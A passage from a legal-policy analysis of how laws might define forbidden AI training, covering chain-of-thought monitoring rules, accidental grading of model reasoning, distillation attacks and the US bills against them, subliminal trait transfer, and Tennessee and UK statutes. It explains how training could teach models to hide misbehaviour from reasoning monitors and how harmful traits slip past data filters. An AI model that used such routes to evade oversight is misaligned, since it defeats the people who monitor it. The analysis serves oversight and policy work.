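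*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) includes language models with billions of weights and reports improvements over strong earlier merging methods. It also makes merging harder to distinguish from training. Merging each layer separately can go wrong, because a change in an early layer alters what all the later layers receive. This method therefore merges the network's components in the order in which they run. For each one, it passes sample data through the partly merged model, estimates how the original components behave, and calculates merged weights to fit. "Training-free" here means that nobody optimises the model further on labelled data. A prosecutor could reply that the developer has fitted weights to data, which is a fair description of training. If a statute used the word "training" without defining it, a court would have to settle the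 question.

These results concern accuracy on ordinary tasks, but it is fairly safe to infer that the same operations could also produce the behaviour in the test cases.

### A laboratory rule about the training signal

AI companies have also written structural rules for themselves, including one about the signal field. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published the guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning.

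Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and monitoring software and staff check it for signs of trouble. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If a grader's score depended on the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that raises the score, and the text would become less reliable as evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, states the more general principle that developers should train only on the output and never on the signal that shows when a model is misbehaving. Because his version defines the forbidden signal by its role, it would also cover monitoring methods that read something other than the written reasoning.

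OpenAI's rule, as reported, prohibits giving the grader access to the model's reasoning, even if the reasoning doesn't affect the grade. An engineer can check compliance just by reading the text the grader receives.

The same wording mentions automated graders, so it appears not to cover a human rater who reads the reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, although their heading sounds broader. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists it as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". The guidelines are voluntary, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

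Banning all training on written reasoning to close these gaps would also prohibit legitimate work. Developers use examples of written reasoning to teach models to reason, in some cases about safety rules that the model should consult before it answers. In 2023, OpenAI researchers argued that rewarding each step of the reasoning was the safer approach because it encourages a process that people endorse. The present rule would forbid using an automated grader to give those rewards. Both positions are reasonable, but a statute that adopted either in 2023 might have needed rewriting by 2026.

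### Direct and indirect effects on the reasoning

The signal is direct when a grader reads the reasoning and its score feeds into training. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly, without any grader having seen it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how rewards for the final output can spill over into the reasoning, and how a model trained on outputs from earlier models may inherit their faults. Redwood considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading it reviewed, and thinks that campaigners and company staff would be wrong to focus too much on the grading.

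OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also supports this. It reports that better pre-training and some changes in network design made models more capable without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could give models more control over what they write there. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. A developer could therefore follow the rule about graders exactly and still end up with a model whose reasoning reveals less.

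Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds*, a commentary published on the legal site Lawfare, that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A law with that aim would have to measure how easy a model is to monitor, because a rule about graders addresses only one of the things that can make monitoring harder. OpenAI says it now makes this evaluation during training and before deployment.

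### Accidental breaches

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let graders see models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research, this happened during the training of several recent OpenAI models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. At Anthropic, the error affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI discovered its mistakes after building an automatic detection system and running it over past training.

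OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the company's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that this measure did not change.

Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. He still had doubts about small effects. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of cases, and current models undergo so much training that even weak pressure might add up. OpenAI treats the exact amount as a commercial secret, so outsiders cannot work out the limit. OpenAI also ran separate experiments, nearly all with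 more affected samples than any released model had, and saw little change in the features of the reasoning that it tested. Redwood accepted those results but pointed out that other features might change faster. It put the chance that the models had learned to leave out signs of dangerous goals at perhaps 3%.

A court applying the rule as worded could ignore this debate and find that the company broke the rule because the grader could see the reasoning. That would simplify a trial, but the rule treats harmless and damaging slips alike, and because it has no scale limit, a single exposed attempt counts as a breach. A legislature that copied the rule would need to set a tolerance or require that the company knew about the exposure. If the offence required knowledge, both companies would probably escape conviction for the period before they discovered the exposure. A duty to scan training runs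 regularly would deal with that period better.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* blames Anthropic's procedures for the incidents. It adds that protecting readable reasoning had not been a top priority because the company did not rely much on it in its risk report. It also says the incidents do not represent Anthropic's safety work more broadly. A clearly worded prohibition evidently isn't enough when a training system has many parts and nobody regularly checks what each grader receives.

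### Whether a developer can check in advance

The best argument for structural definitions is that a developer can find out whether a plan is legal before starting, which gives the fair notice that criminal law requires. An engineer can read a training script and see which weights it changes, which files it uses and what it sends to the grader, without having to predict how the finished model will behave. An inspector can also stop a project before there is a model to copy, whereas a test of the finished model comes too late if somebody has already published the weights.

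This advantage shrinks as the fields become vaguer. An inspector can easily find "gradient descent" in a script, but may have to examine thousands of ratings to identify "scores that favour such texts". Proof after the event also depends on records, because finished weights seldom show which texts or scores a developer used. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts of its agents' activity in a form that nobody can edit later. A law could require the same for training scripts, data lists and grader inputs. A large company could comply, but an inspector would be unlikely to find such records on the laptop of someone who merges models as a hobby.

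However, a chatbot that encourages a person to harm himself does the same harm whether its maker used random noise or gradients. Developers who want the behaviour can switch to an operation the definition doesn't cover, and a legislature that keeps widening its definition to follow them ends up regulating most AI development. This is less of a problem for the rule about graders, because a company that adopts it to protect its own monitoring has some reason to respect its purpose, while the developer in case A has a strong incentive to look for a gap.

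For the self-harm chatbot, a drafter would probably do best to leave the search method open, cover added weights, require examples or scores that favour the behaviour, and include a knowledge requirement to keep out ordinary pre-training. This definition covers A, B and E, and also F when the copied outputs show the behaviour. It usually misses G, because that developer does not know what the ratings favour. It does not cover merging or prompting, and the researcher in H still needs an exemption.

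## Definitions by the source of the training data

A law can also define forbidden training by where the data comes from. US lawmakers have used this approach mainly for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. An engineer who distils a commercial chatbot usually runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as does an insurance company that fine-tunes a model on its own files. A definition based on the operation can't separate the two cases, because the difference is in who or what wrote the examples.

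### How distillation works

A language model produces text by giving a probability to every word that could come next. In the classic form of distillation, a developer who controls both models trains the new one, called the student, to match the probabilities of the older one, called the teacher. At each position in the text, training reduces this quantity:

$$L = -\sum_w p_T(w)\,\log p_S(w)$$

Here p_T(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to the word w, and p_S(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the teacher gives "water" a 70% probability and "food" 25% as the next word after "Take each tablet with". A sentence from a leaflet would show only that one writer chose "water". The teacher's probabilities also show that "food" is a reasonable choice, so each example carries more information.

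Outsiders rarely get the teacher model's full output probabilities. A customer sends prompts through an API, a connection that lets software use the model remotely, and receives text. The customer can fine-tune a student model on the teacher's answers, have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as scores in reinforcement learning, or have the teacher write tasks for the student to practise on. A definition limited to imitating a teacher's answers would not cover the last two methods.

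Much distillation is routine and lawful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) complains about the practice but calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that leading developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the results of fine-tuning several small open models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its own R1 model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, says that some companies sell distillation as a service. A ban on all distillation would forbid these uses.

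### What Anthropic and the White House allege

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By its count, they held over 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it described resellers who run networks of false accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

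These are Anthropic's own claims. It says it identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical traces, in some cases with support from other firms. Its post does not include the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for strict controls on chip exports. The technology news site TechInformed reported that none of the three had publicly responded when its article appeared.

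On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memo's central claim, that the government has information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China. After the memo came out, Just Security described the debate as based so far on disclosures by the companies whose models had been targets, though the government may well have intelligence that Anthropic lacks.

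NSTM-4 commits the administration to share information with AI companies, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It creates no offence and, IAPS notes, recognises a legitimate role for distillation, including in developing open models. In September, three federal security agencies issued a joint advisory calling large-scale distillation by six Chinese companies a national security threat, according to Tiwari's review of distillation law for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

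### Gaps in existing law

Tiwari argues that distillation "is not obviously illegal" in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, so it does not protect a model's answers. Trade secret law protects only information that is kept secret, and any customer can obtain the answers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access, but a distiller may have a valid, paid account. The major providers' terms of service forbid using outputs to train competing systems, but those terms bind only the customers who accepted them.

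The closest precedent she finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Any visitor could see any one of the quotes, but a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take so many was improper, even if it broke no other law. It is uncertain whether courts would extend this to distillation, because the website's owner had given the public only implied permission to look up quotes, while an API customer has express permission to send queries.

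### The elements of the two bills

Two bills in the U.S. Congress define a "model extraction attack" rather than distillation. The House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, defines it as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions: it gets round access controls, identity checks or location limits; it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials; or it breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train other models. The Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5252, known as the BLADE Act, has almost the same definition but applies the conditions to "such extraction" rather than "such querying".

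The table removes one element at a time, to show what each of them keeps out.

| Element | What the bills require | What they would also cover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A closed model with an American owner | Training on the outputs of openly published models, or of foreign companies' models |
| Act | Extracting capabilities, by querying in the House text | Buying answers that somebody else collected |
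| Purpose | Replicating, developing, training or improving another model | A teenager in Shanghai who uses a false address to get help with homework |
| Manner of access | No authorisation, and evasion of controls, false credentials or a breach of terms | Companies that compress their own models, and customers who pay for permitted distillation |
| Actor | A foreign person or company | American start-ups that break a provider's terms |

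The purpose element is wider than the phrase "model theft" suggests, because the new model need not compete with the original or resemble it. For example, a doctoral student meets the definition if he trains a small spelling corrector on a chatbot's answers and the provider's terms forbid training other models on them.

There is no minimum scale either, even though "Large-scale" appears in the Senate bill's title. Volume matters only as evidence of a person's purpose, which officials may infer from the quantity, pattern and timing of the requests, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic described similar signs in its disclosure. For example, it reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

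The actor element is partly circular, because both bills cover any foreign person who carries out or attempts an extraction attack, including the Brazilian student. They also cover foreign companies based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", meaning China, Russia or another country that officials designate from an existing export-control list. Neither bill covers Americans. The Senate bill treats any company organised under US law as American, including a Chinese developer's US subsidiary, but officials who identified the parent as an attacker would have to penalise the subsidiary too. The House bill, as introduced, leaves "United States person" undefined.

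Neither bill makes extraction a crime. Officials would identify the attackers and publish a list of their names. They could then cut the attackers off from American technology and finance by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and by imposing sanctions that freeze their property. Violating the sanctions carries criminal and civil penalties, which could apply to an American cloud company that keeps serving a sanctioned developer.

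The bills differ in how much discretion they give the government. Under the House bill, a committee of agencies votes on whether to add an attacker to the Entity List, and the President "may" impose sanctions. The committee votes only on attackers identified in the routine assessments that follow the first one. Those cover only attacks after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns that Anthropic reported would not be enough for a listing under this provision. The Senate bill also covers past attacks and makes both penalties mandatory ("shall"), though the President can waive either by certifying that a waiver is in the national interest. Just Security favors discretion because a government can use the threat of penalties in negotiations if it is free to withdraw that threat.

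### How far the bills have got

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 to send it to the full House with one amendment, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). According to IAPS, the amendment moved the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In June Huizenga proposed adding the bill's whole text to another measure, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). That version defines an attack the same way the bill did in April.

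Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act on 5 August with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. Tiwari wrote in November that both bills remained in committee. Neither is law, but the unanimous vote and bipartisan support suggest that the basic definition has few opponents in Congress.

### Private terms as a public boundary

The most serious objection to the definition concerns its reliance on terms of service. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the House bill but argues that federal sanctions should not depend on a private contract. Terms vary between providers, change often and forbid some conduct that poses little security risk. Under the bills, a company could change whether a customer's conduct is lawful by adding or deleting one clause in its terms.

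As a boundary, terms of service have the advantage that a developer can read them before he starts. But they may be stricter than what providers enforce. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that distillation into smaller, less advanced systems is tolerated. A foreign developer who relied on that tolerance would still meet the definition if the terms forbade such distillation, and would depend on officials choosing to leave him alone, much as florists do under Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act.

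Maldonado would define the conduct as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities. The bill's sponsors describe it similarly. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes attacks that typically evade technical controls, use fraudulent credentials "and" violate terms of use. The bill joins these conditions with "or", so a breach of terms is enough by itself. Courts have argued for decades over a missing "and" in the Federal Analogue Act, but Congress can still choose between the two words in this bill.

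Her version would not cover a foreign company that opens and pays for an account in its own name, then trains a rival model on the answers in breach of the terms. Tiwari wants the law to cover such conduct, including when Americans do it. She proposes a statute against systematic, large-scale extraction through authorised access for the purpose of replicating a competitor's model. The statute would need a threshold for "large-scale", which neither bill supplies, but it would not depend on the provider's choice of terms.

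### Research and evidence

Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. Both bills already exclude models whose weights are public, and both state that authorised training is a legitimate research method. The sponsors' answer to the worry about research is this second provision, which protects anyone who has the owner's permission. A foreign academic who wants to study a company's model critically may not get that permission. If he trains a detector on the model's harmful answers, as the researcher in case H might, whether he counts as an attacker depends on the company's terms.

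The best evidence of extraction is in the provider's logs, which show who sent the requests and when. Maldonado expects the public list of attackers to rest mainly on what AI companies disclose, with little independent checking, and she wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. Both bills make such a summary harder to publish because they bar officials from releasing a company's confidential information without its consent. A developer could be listed without seeing the records used against it, and its accuser could be a competitor.

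### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company's work.

Anthropic's figures do not show how much these companies depend on distillation. The 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil its own model into smaller ones, so they would be a modest addition to a training programme of that size. The 13 million it attributes to MiniMax could matter far more. But an exchange is not necessarily a useful training example, and the figures leave out anything the companies took from other providers. A reasonable guess is that distillation saves these companies time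 and money, but whether they would be far behind without it is unknown.

The sponsors' main reply is about cost and timing. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an estimate from Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsored a later bill, that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the spending. The article gives no source for the estimate. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that H.R. 8283 closes a loophole in export controls, since a company that can't buy enough chips to train a model independently can distil an American one. Anthropic adds that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so it sees export controls and restrictions on distillation as supporting each other.

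Both bills require an assessment of the economic and security consequences of extraction, which might show how much distillation contributed. Under the House bill, the government would have the findings before it decided on sanctions. The Senate bill gives the government 210 days after enactment both to report the findings to Congress and to add every identified attacker to the Entity List, so a finding that distillation had contributed little could affect the penalty only through a presidential waiver.

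### Leaving the definition to NIST and industry

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides introduced on 22 October 2026, leaves the definition of distillation attacks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that NIST would have 180 days to begin working with industry on a definition and on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing attacks. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the definition or the standards. The House referred the bill to the committee on science, space and technology.

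According to Johnson, NIST would have to separate attacks from the ordinary sharing of open models. It could consult engineers about borderline cases and revise the definition as methods change, which Congress does slowly. But the companies whose models others distil would help write the definition, and they have a commercial interest in making it broad. This does little harm while the standards are voluntary. The risk would grow if a later statute attached sanctions to NIST's definition, since wording that works as security advice may be far too loose for a penalty.

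Sources differ on which countries the bill lists. Johnson names Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, while MeriTalk and The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* add Cuba.

### Second-hand outputs and chains of students

A developer can learn from a teacher model without querying it. Suppose a Chinese company hires a broker in Singapore to collect Claude's answers through false accounts. Both bills cover the broker, because it queries the model so that somebody can train another one. They also cover the company, because the list of attackers includes those who "directed" an attack.

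The result changes if the broker collected the answers earlier and sells the same file to anyone who wants it. The conditions in the House text apply to querying the model, which the buyer has not done. Under the Senate's broader term, "extraction", officials could argue that a buyer extracts the model's capabilities by training on its answers, and that this breaks the owner's terms. The buyer would reply that he never accepted those terms. Congress could still use them to define what outsiders may do, but it should say so plainly if that is its intent.

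The bills do not cover American brokers. Their separate category for suppliers of fraudulent accounts is also limited to foreigners. A foreign developer could therefore buy from an American broker without either of them being an attacker, at least under the House text. Ordinary users, usually with no thought of training a model, also post chatbot conversations online, where anyone can collect them.

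The same problem arises when models are distilled in a chain. Suppose a company distils Claude and openly publishes the resulting model, and a second company then trains on that model's answers. The second company has used an open model, so it falls outside both bills, although some of what its own model learned came from Claude. Just Security cites an analysis which found that extracted capabilities spread among Chinese developers through open releases and published techniques, which controls on particular companies can't easily stop.

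A drafter could add "directly or indirectly", but the definition would then cover nearly every new model, because the web now contains a great deal of chatbot-written text and new models learn indirectly from closed American ones by training on it. The earlier ban on training with "prohibited examples" had the same defect. Requiring that a minimum share of the training data come from the closed models would narrow the definition, as would requiring that the developer knew where the data came from. Proof would depend on technical tests for whether one model descends from another. That question also matters under state laws that count distilled models as covered models.

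### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The structural definition suited to the self-harm chatbot covers case F, the student of the model from case A, only when the outputs it copies encourage self-harm. Experiments from 2025 suggest this leaves a gap.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The fine-tuned copy named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model that had not been instructed to love owls did not have this effect.

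The team repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. It fine-tuned a teacher on computer code with hidden security flaws, a kind of training known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This time the filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining data gave harmful or similarly disturbing answers to open questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. AI classifiers prompted to look for the traits in the data could not reliably find them.

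The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Let Δ_T be the small change in the weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let Δ_S be the first training step of a student that starts from the same base and imitates the teacher's outputs. Then, approximately,

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \alpha\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

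where α sets the size of the step and J records how each weight affects the outputs on the training data. The left side measures how far the two changes point in the same direction. The right side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about, and it usually points partly towards it. If the student began from different weights, Δ_T would have no such meaning for it. The result holds only for small changes, so the experiments are the main evidence that the effect survives a full training run.

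This matters little for the campaigns Anthropic described. The Chinese companies presumably trained their own models, which do not share a base with Claude, so on this evidence the student models would learn mainly what the answers visibly contain. It matters more for the test cases, because people who alter open models often start from the same few bases. A developer could have the model from case A produce lists of numbers, train a fresh copy of the same base on them, and perhaps pass on some of the behaviour without using a single prohibited example. A content filter would not stop the attempt, although Cloud and colleagues did not test encouragement of self-harm, and a rate of 10% is well short of reliable copying.

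A definition by source could forbid training a model on any output of a model that the developer knows to encourage self-harm, whatever the output contains. This covers case F in full. It misses A to E in their usual forms, because none of those developers needs a teacher model with the behaviour, so it could only supplement a rule about examples and scores. It would cover the version of G in which a developer knowingly uses such a teacher for an innocent task and the training data passes on the behaviour. It would also cover the researcher in H if he trained his detector on the outputs of such a model, which is an obvious way to build one. Proof would require a record of which model produced each set of training data, and a broker who sells a file of number lists has a strong incentive to omit that record.

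## Definitions by what the model is trained to do

A definition by purpose classifies training by the behaviour the developer is trying to produce, and it need not specify the method or the source of the data. It covers training on number lists, novels or chat logs if the aim is to produce the forbidden behaviour.

### Tennessee's eight forbidden purposes

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493*, which Senator Becky Massey filed on 18 December 2025, was a sweeping attempt at such a law. As introduced, it would have made it a crime to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things. The right-hand column lists ordinary products that arguably fit the same words.

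| Forbidden purpose | Ordinary products that may fit |
|---|---|
| Encourage or otherwise support suicide | Few, perhaps a chatbot that explains the law on assisted dying |
| Encourage or otherwise support criminal homicide | Few |
| Provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations | Most general chatbots |
| Develop an emotional relationship with someone, or act as a companion | Companion apps, and perhaps any friendly chatbot that remembers its users |
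| Act, or give information, as if it were a licensed health professional | Simulated doctors for training nurses |
| Act as a sentient human, or imitate human contact so that someone would feel a friendship could develop | Many general chatbots |
| Encourage someone to withdraw from family, friends or carers, or to give the AI financial or other sensitive information | A bank's chatbot that asks for an account number |
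| Simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice or mannerisms | Nearly all chatbots, and voice assistants |

The first two purposes are narrow, and so is the clause about isolating people from their families. The rest mostly describe things that companies sell openly. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) makes this objection about simulating a human being, since chatbots are meant to hold human-like conversations. Its further claim that developers can't train a model to be conversational while leaving out companionship and advice goes too far, because companies already train chatbots to refuse some requests while chatting normally about everything else. But a developer would struggle to tell when a sympathetic answer becomes "emotional support".

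Supporters had a reason for covering more than suicide. PPC Land, a trade news site for marketers, reports that Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, told a state advisory council that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and discouraged him from seeking human help. He blames designs that keep people engaged during a crisis. If he is right, the harm can build up over months of warm conversation without the chatbot ever mentioning suicide. A ban on all emotional support would cover such conversations, but also many that are harmless or helpful.

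The breadth was much more serious because a breach would have been a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee. Policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted by PPC Land, put the sentence at 15 to 25 years in prison. An injured person could also have sued for actual damages or a fixed $150,000, and a court could have ordered the developer to shut the system down or retrain it.

The bill tried to exempt some ordinary products, including customer service bots, limited video game characters and simple smart speakers, but it excluded them only from its definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot". The offence covered training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined separately and far more broadly. A customer service bot with a human voice would therefore still count as artificial intelligence that simulates a human being. A judge might apply the exclusions to the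 offence because they would otherwise have no effect, but few companies would want to risk a felony charge on that argument.

### What counted as training

The bill defined training as "utilizing sets of data and other information to teach an artificial intelligence system", so that it can later make decisions from the inputs it receives. The definition does not mention weights or gradients, so switching from LoRA to one of its variants, or to gradient-free search, would not have helped a defendant. The bill's list of purposes was meant to limit which training it covered.

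The definition still had gaps. A person who averages two downloaded models uses no data, so he has probably not trained anything under the definition. A defence lawyer could also argue that fine-tuning isn't covered, because the original model could already make decisions. A court would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would exclude much of what the bill was aimed at.

Another clause extended "train" to developing a large language model when the developer "knows that the model will be used to teach the A.I." In distillation, for example, someone who builds a teacher model knowing that a customer will use it to train a companion chatbot would count as training the chatbot.

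PPC Land suggests that the clause might also cover companies such as OpenAI and Google if others turn their models into companions. The wording makes this doubtful, because a customer who fine-tunes a base model turns that model into the companion rather than using it to teach another. But developers also use commercial models to write and grade training examples, and any large AI company knows that some of its customers do this. The clause requires the company to know that its model will teach another AI, but doesn't specify whether it must also know what that AI will learn. The word "knowingly" in the offence itself might impose that requirement.

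### How the felony became a study

The legislature removed the bill's criminal offence before passing it. On 23 April 2026 the Senate replaced the whole text with provisions for an advisory council to study AI safety, and passed the bill 27–0. A House amendment the same day gave the study to TACIR, a state commission that researches policy for the legislature. The House approved this version 88–0 and the Senate accepted it 26–4, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026). The governor signed it on 22 May as Public Chapter 1066.

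The commission must report to the governor and the speakers of both chambers by 31 January 2027. LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026) could easily mislead readers about what was enacted, because it marks the bill as enacted above a summary that begins with the felony and mentions the study only near the end.

TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) paraphrases the original offence as knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause one of several harms". This is much broader than the bill, which forbade training an AI *to* do those things. The developer in case G, whose model turns harmful as a side effect, has trained it in a way that might cause harm without training it to cause harm. If the commission recommends a new offence, it will have to choose between the two wordings.

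Tennessee did pass a much narrower law on one of the eight subjects. Mondaq's *Tennessee Joins States Regulating Use Of AI In Mental Health* explains that Senate Bill 1580 bars developers and deployers from advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional, with civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. An investigator can check compliance by reading the company's advertisements.

### Narrower bans on image tools

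Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence limited to tools for producing child sexual abuse (CSA) images. It is a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing made or adapted so that people can use it to produce such images or help produce them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover an adapter file. "Make or adapt" covers merging as well as training, so a drafter does not need to define training. In the House of Lords, the minister Lord Hanson described the government's late changes to the offence as minor drafting to make it clear and consistent across the UK (Hansard, 2026).

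Section 72 was not yet in force on 28 July 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it takes effect on a date the government sets by regulations.

A separate offence in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people, and carries up to three years in prison. A person commits it by making, adapting or supplying a thing for that use, but not by merely possessing one. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think he made, adapted or supplied it for that use. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just by claiming that he privately intended something else. He has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool being used without the consent of the people shown.

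From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act will also prohibit AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act's existing prohibitions cover selling, deploying and using AI systems, but not training them. A ban of that kind applies at a later stage than the British offences, which can apply as soon as somebody makes the tool.

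All these bans are easier to write than a ban on emotional support because the output is usually unlawful. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, British law already treats a realistic AI-generated image much like a photograph, while a different offence covers obviously artificial ones. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted there, sees a possible grey area for images in between. That grey area matters less for section 72, which counts both kinds as CSA images.

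### Proving what a tool is for

Prosecutors can rarely observe a developer's purpose directly. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shows how a law can let them prove it from other evidence. The Act bans trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on films, music and software. Under section 1201, a tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

- somebody primarily designed or produced it to break such locks
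- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from breaking them
- the seller, or somebody working with the seller, knowingly markets it for breaking them

For an AI model, evidence of primary design would include the training examples, the instructions to graders and the developer's messages to colleagues. A reward that rises whenever a chatbot encourages self-harm would be strong evidence that the chatbot was designed to do so. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants argued that programmers had written DVD-unlocking software to help Linux users play films. The judge held that this motive didn't matter, because the software was designed to break the encryption.

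The test about other uses does not require evidence of what anyone was thinking. A general chatbot passes because people use it for homework and recipes, while an adapter that only makes a chatbot encourage self-harm fails. Lawmakers would have to drop the word "commercially", because hobbyists give adapters away and many harmless ones have no commercial value. They would also have to decide how to treat the researcher in case H, whose model may have no other use either.

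Marketing is often the easiest evidence to find. A person who shares an adapter normally describes and tags it so that others can find it, and a prosecutor can save a copy of the page. But a test based on marketing doesn't cover anyone who builds a tool for himself or passes it to friends without comment, so it works best alongside the other two tests.

Tennessee already uses a test of this general kind for tools that imitate people. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a state law creates civil liability for distributing technology whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A similar primary-purpose test in Senate Bill 1493 would have excluded most general chatbots.

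### Intending, knowing and foreseeing

Criminal law distinguishes several states of mind. In Tennessee, a person causes a result intentionally if he wants it, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. He is reckless if he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. He is criminally negligent if he should have seen such a risk but didn't.

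"Knowingly train artificial intelligence to" encourage suicide could mean that the developer must be aiming at that behaviour. It could also mean that he only has to know the model will sometimes behave that way. For a large chatbot the difference is enormous. If p is the chance of a harmful answer in one conversation with a distressed user, and n is the number of such conversations, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

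$$1-(1-p)^n$$

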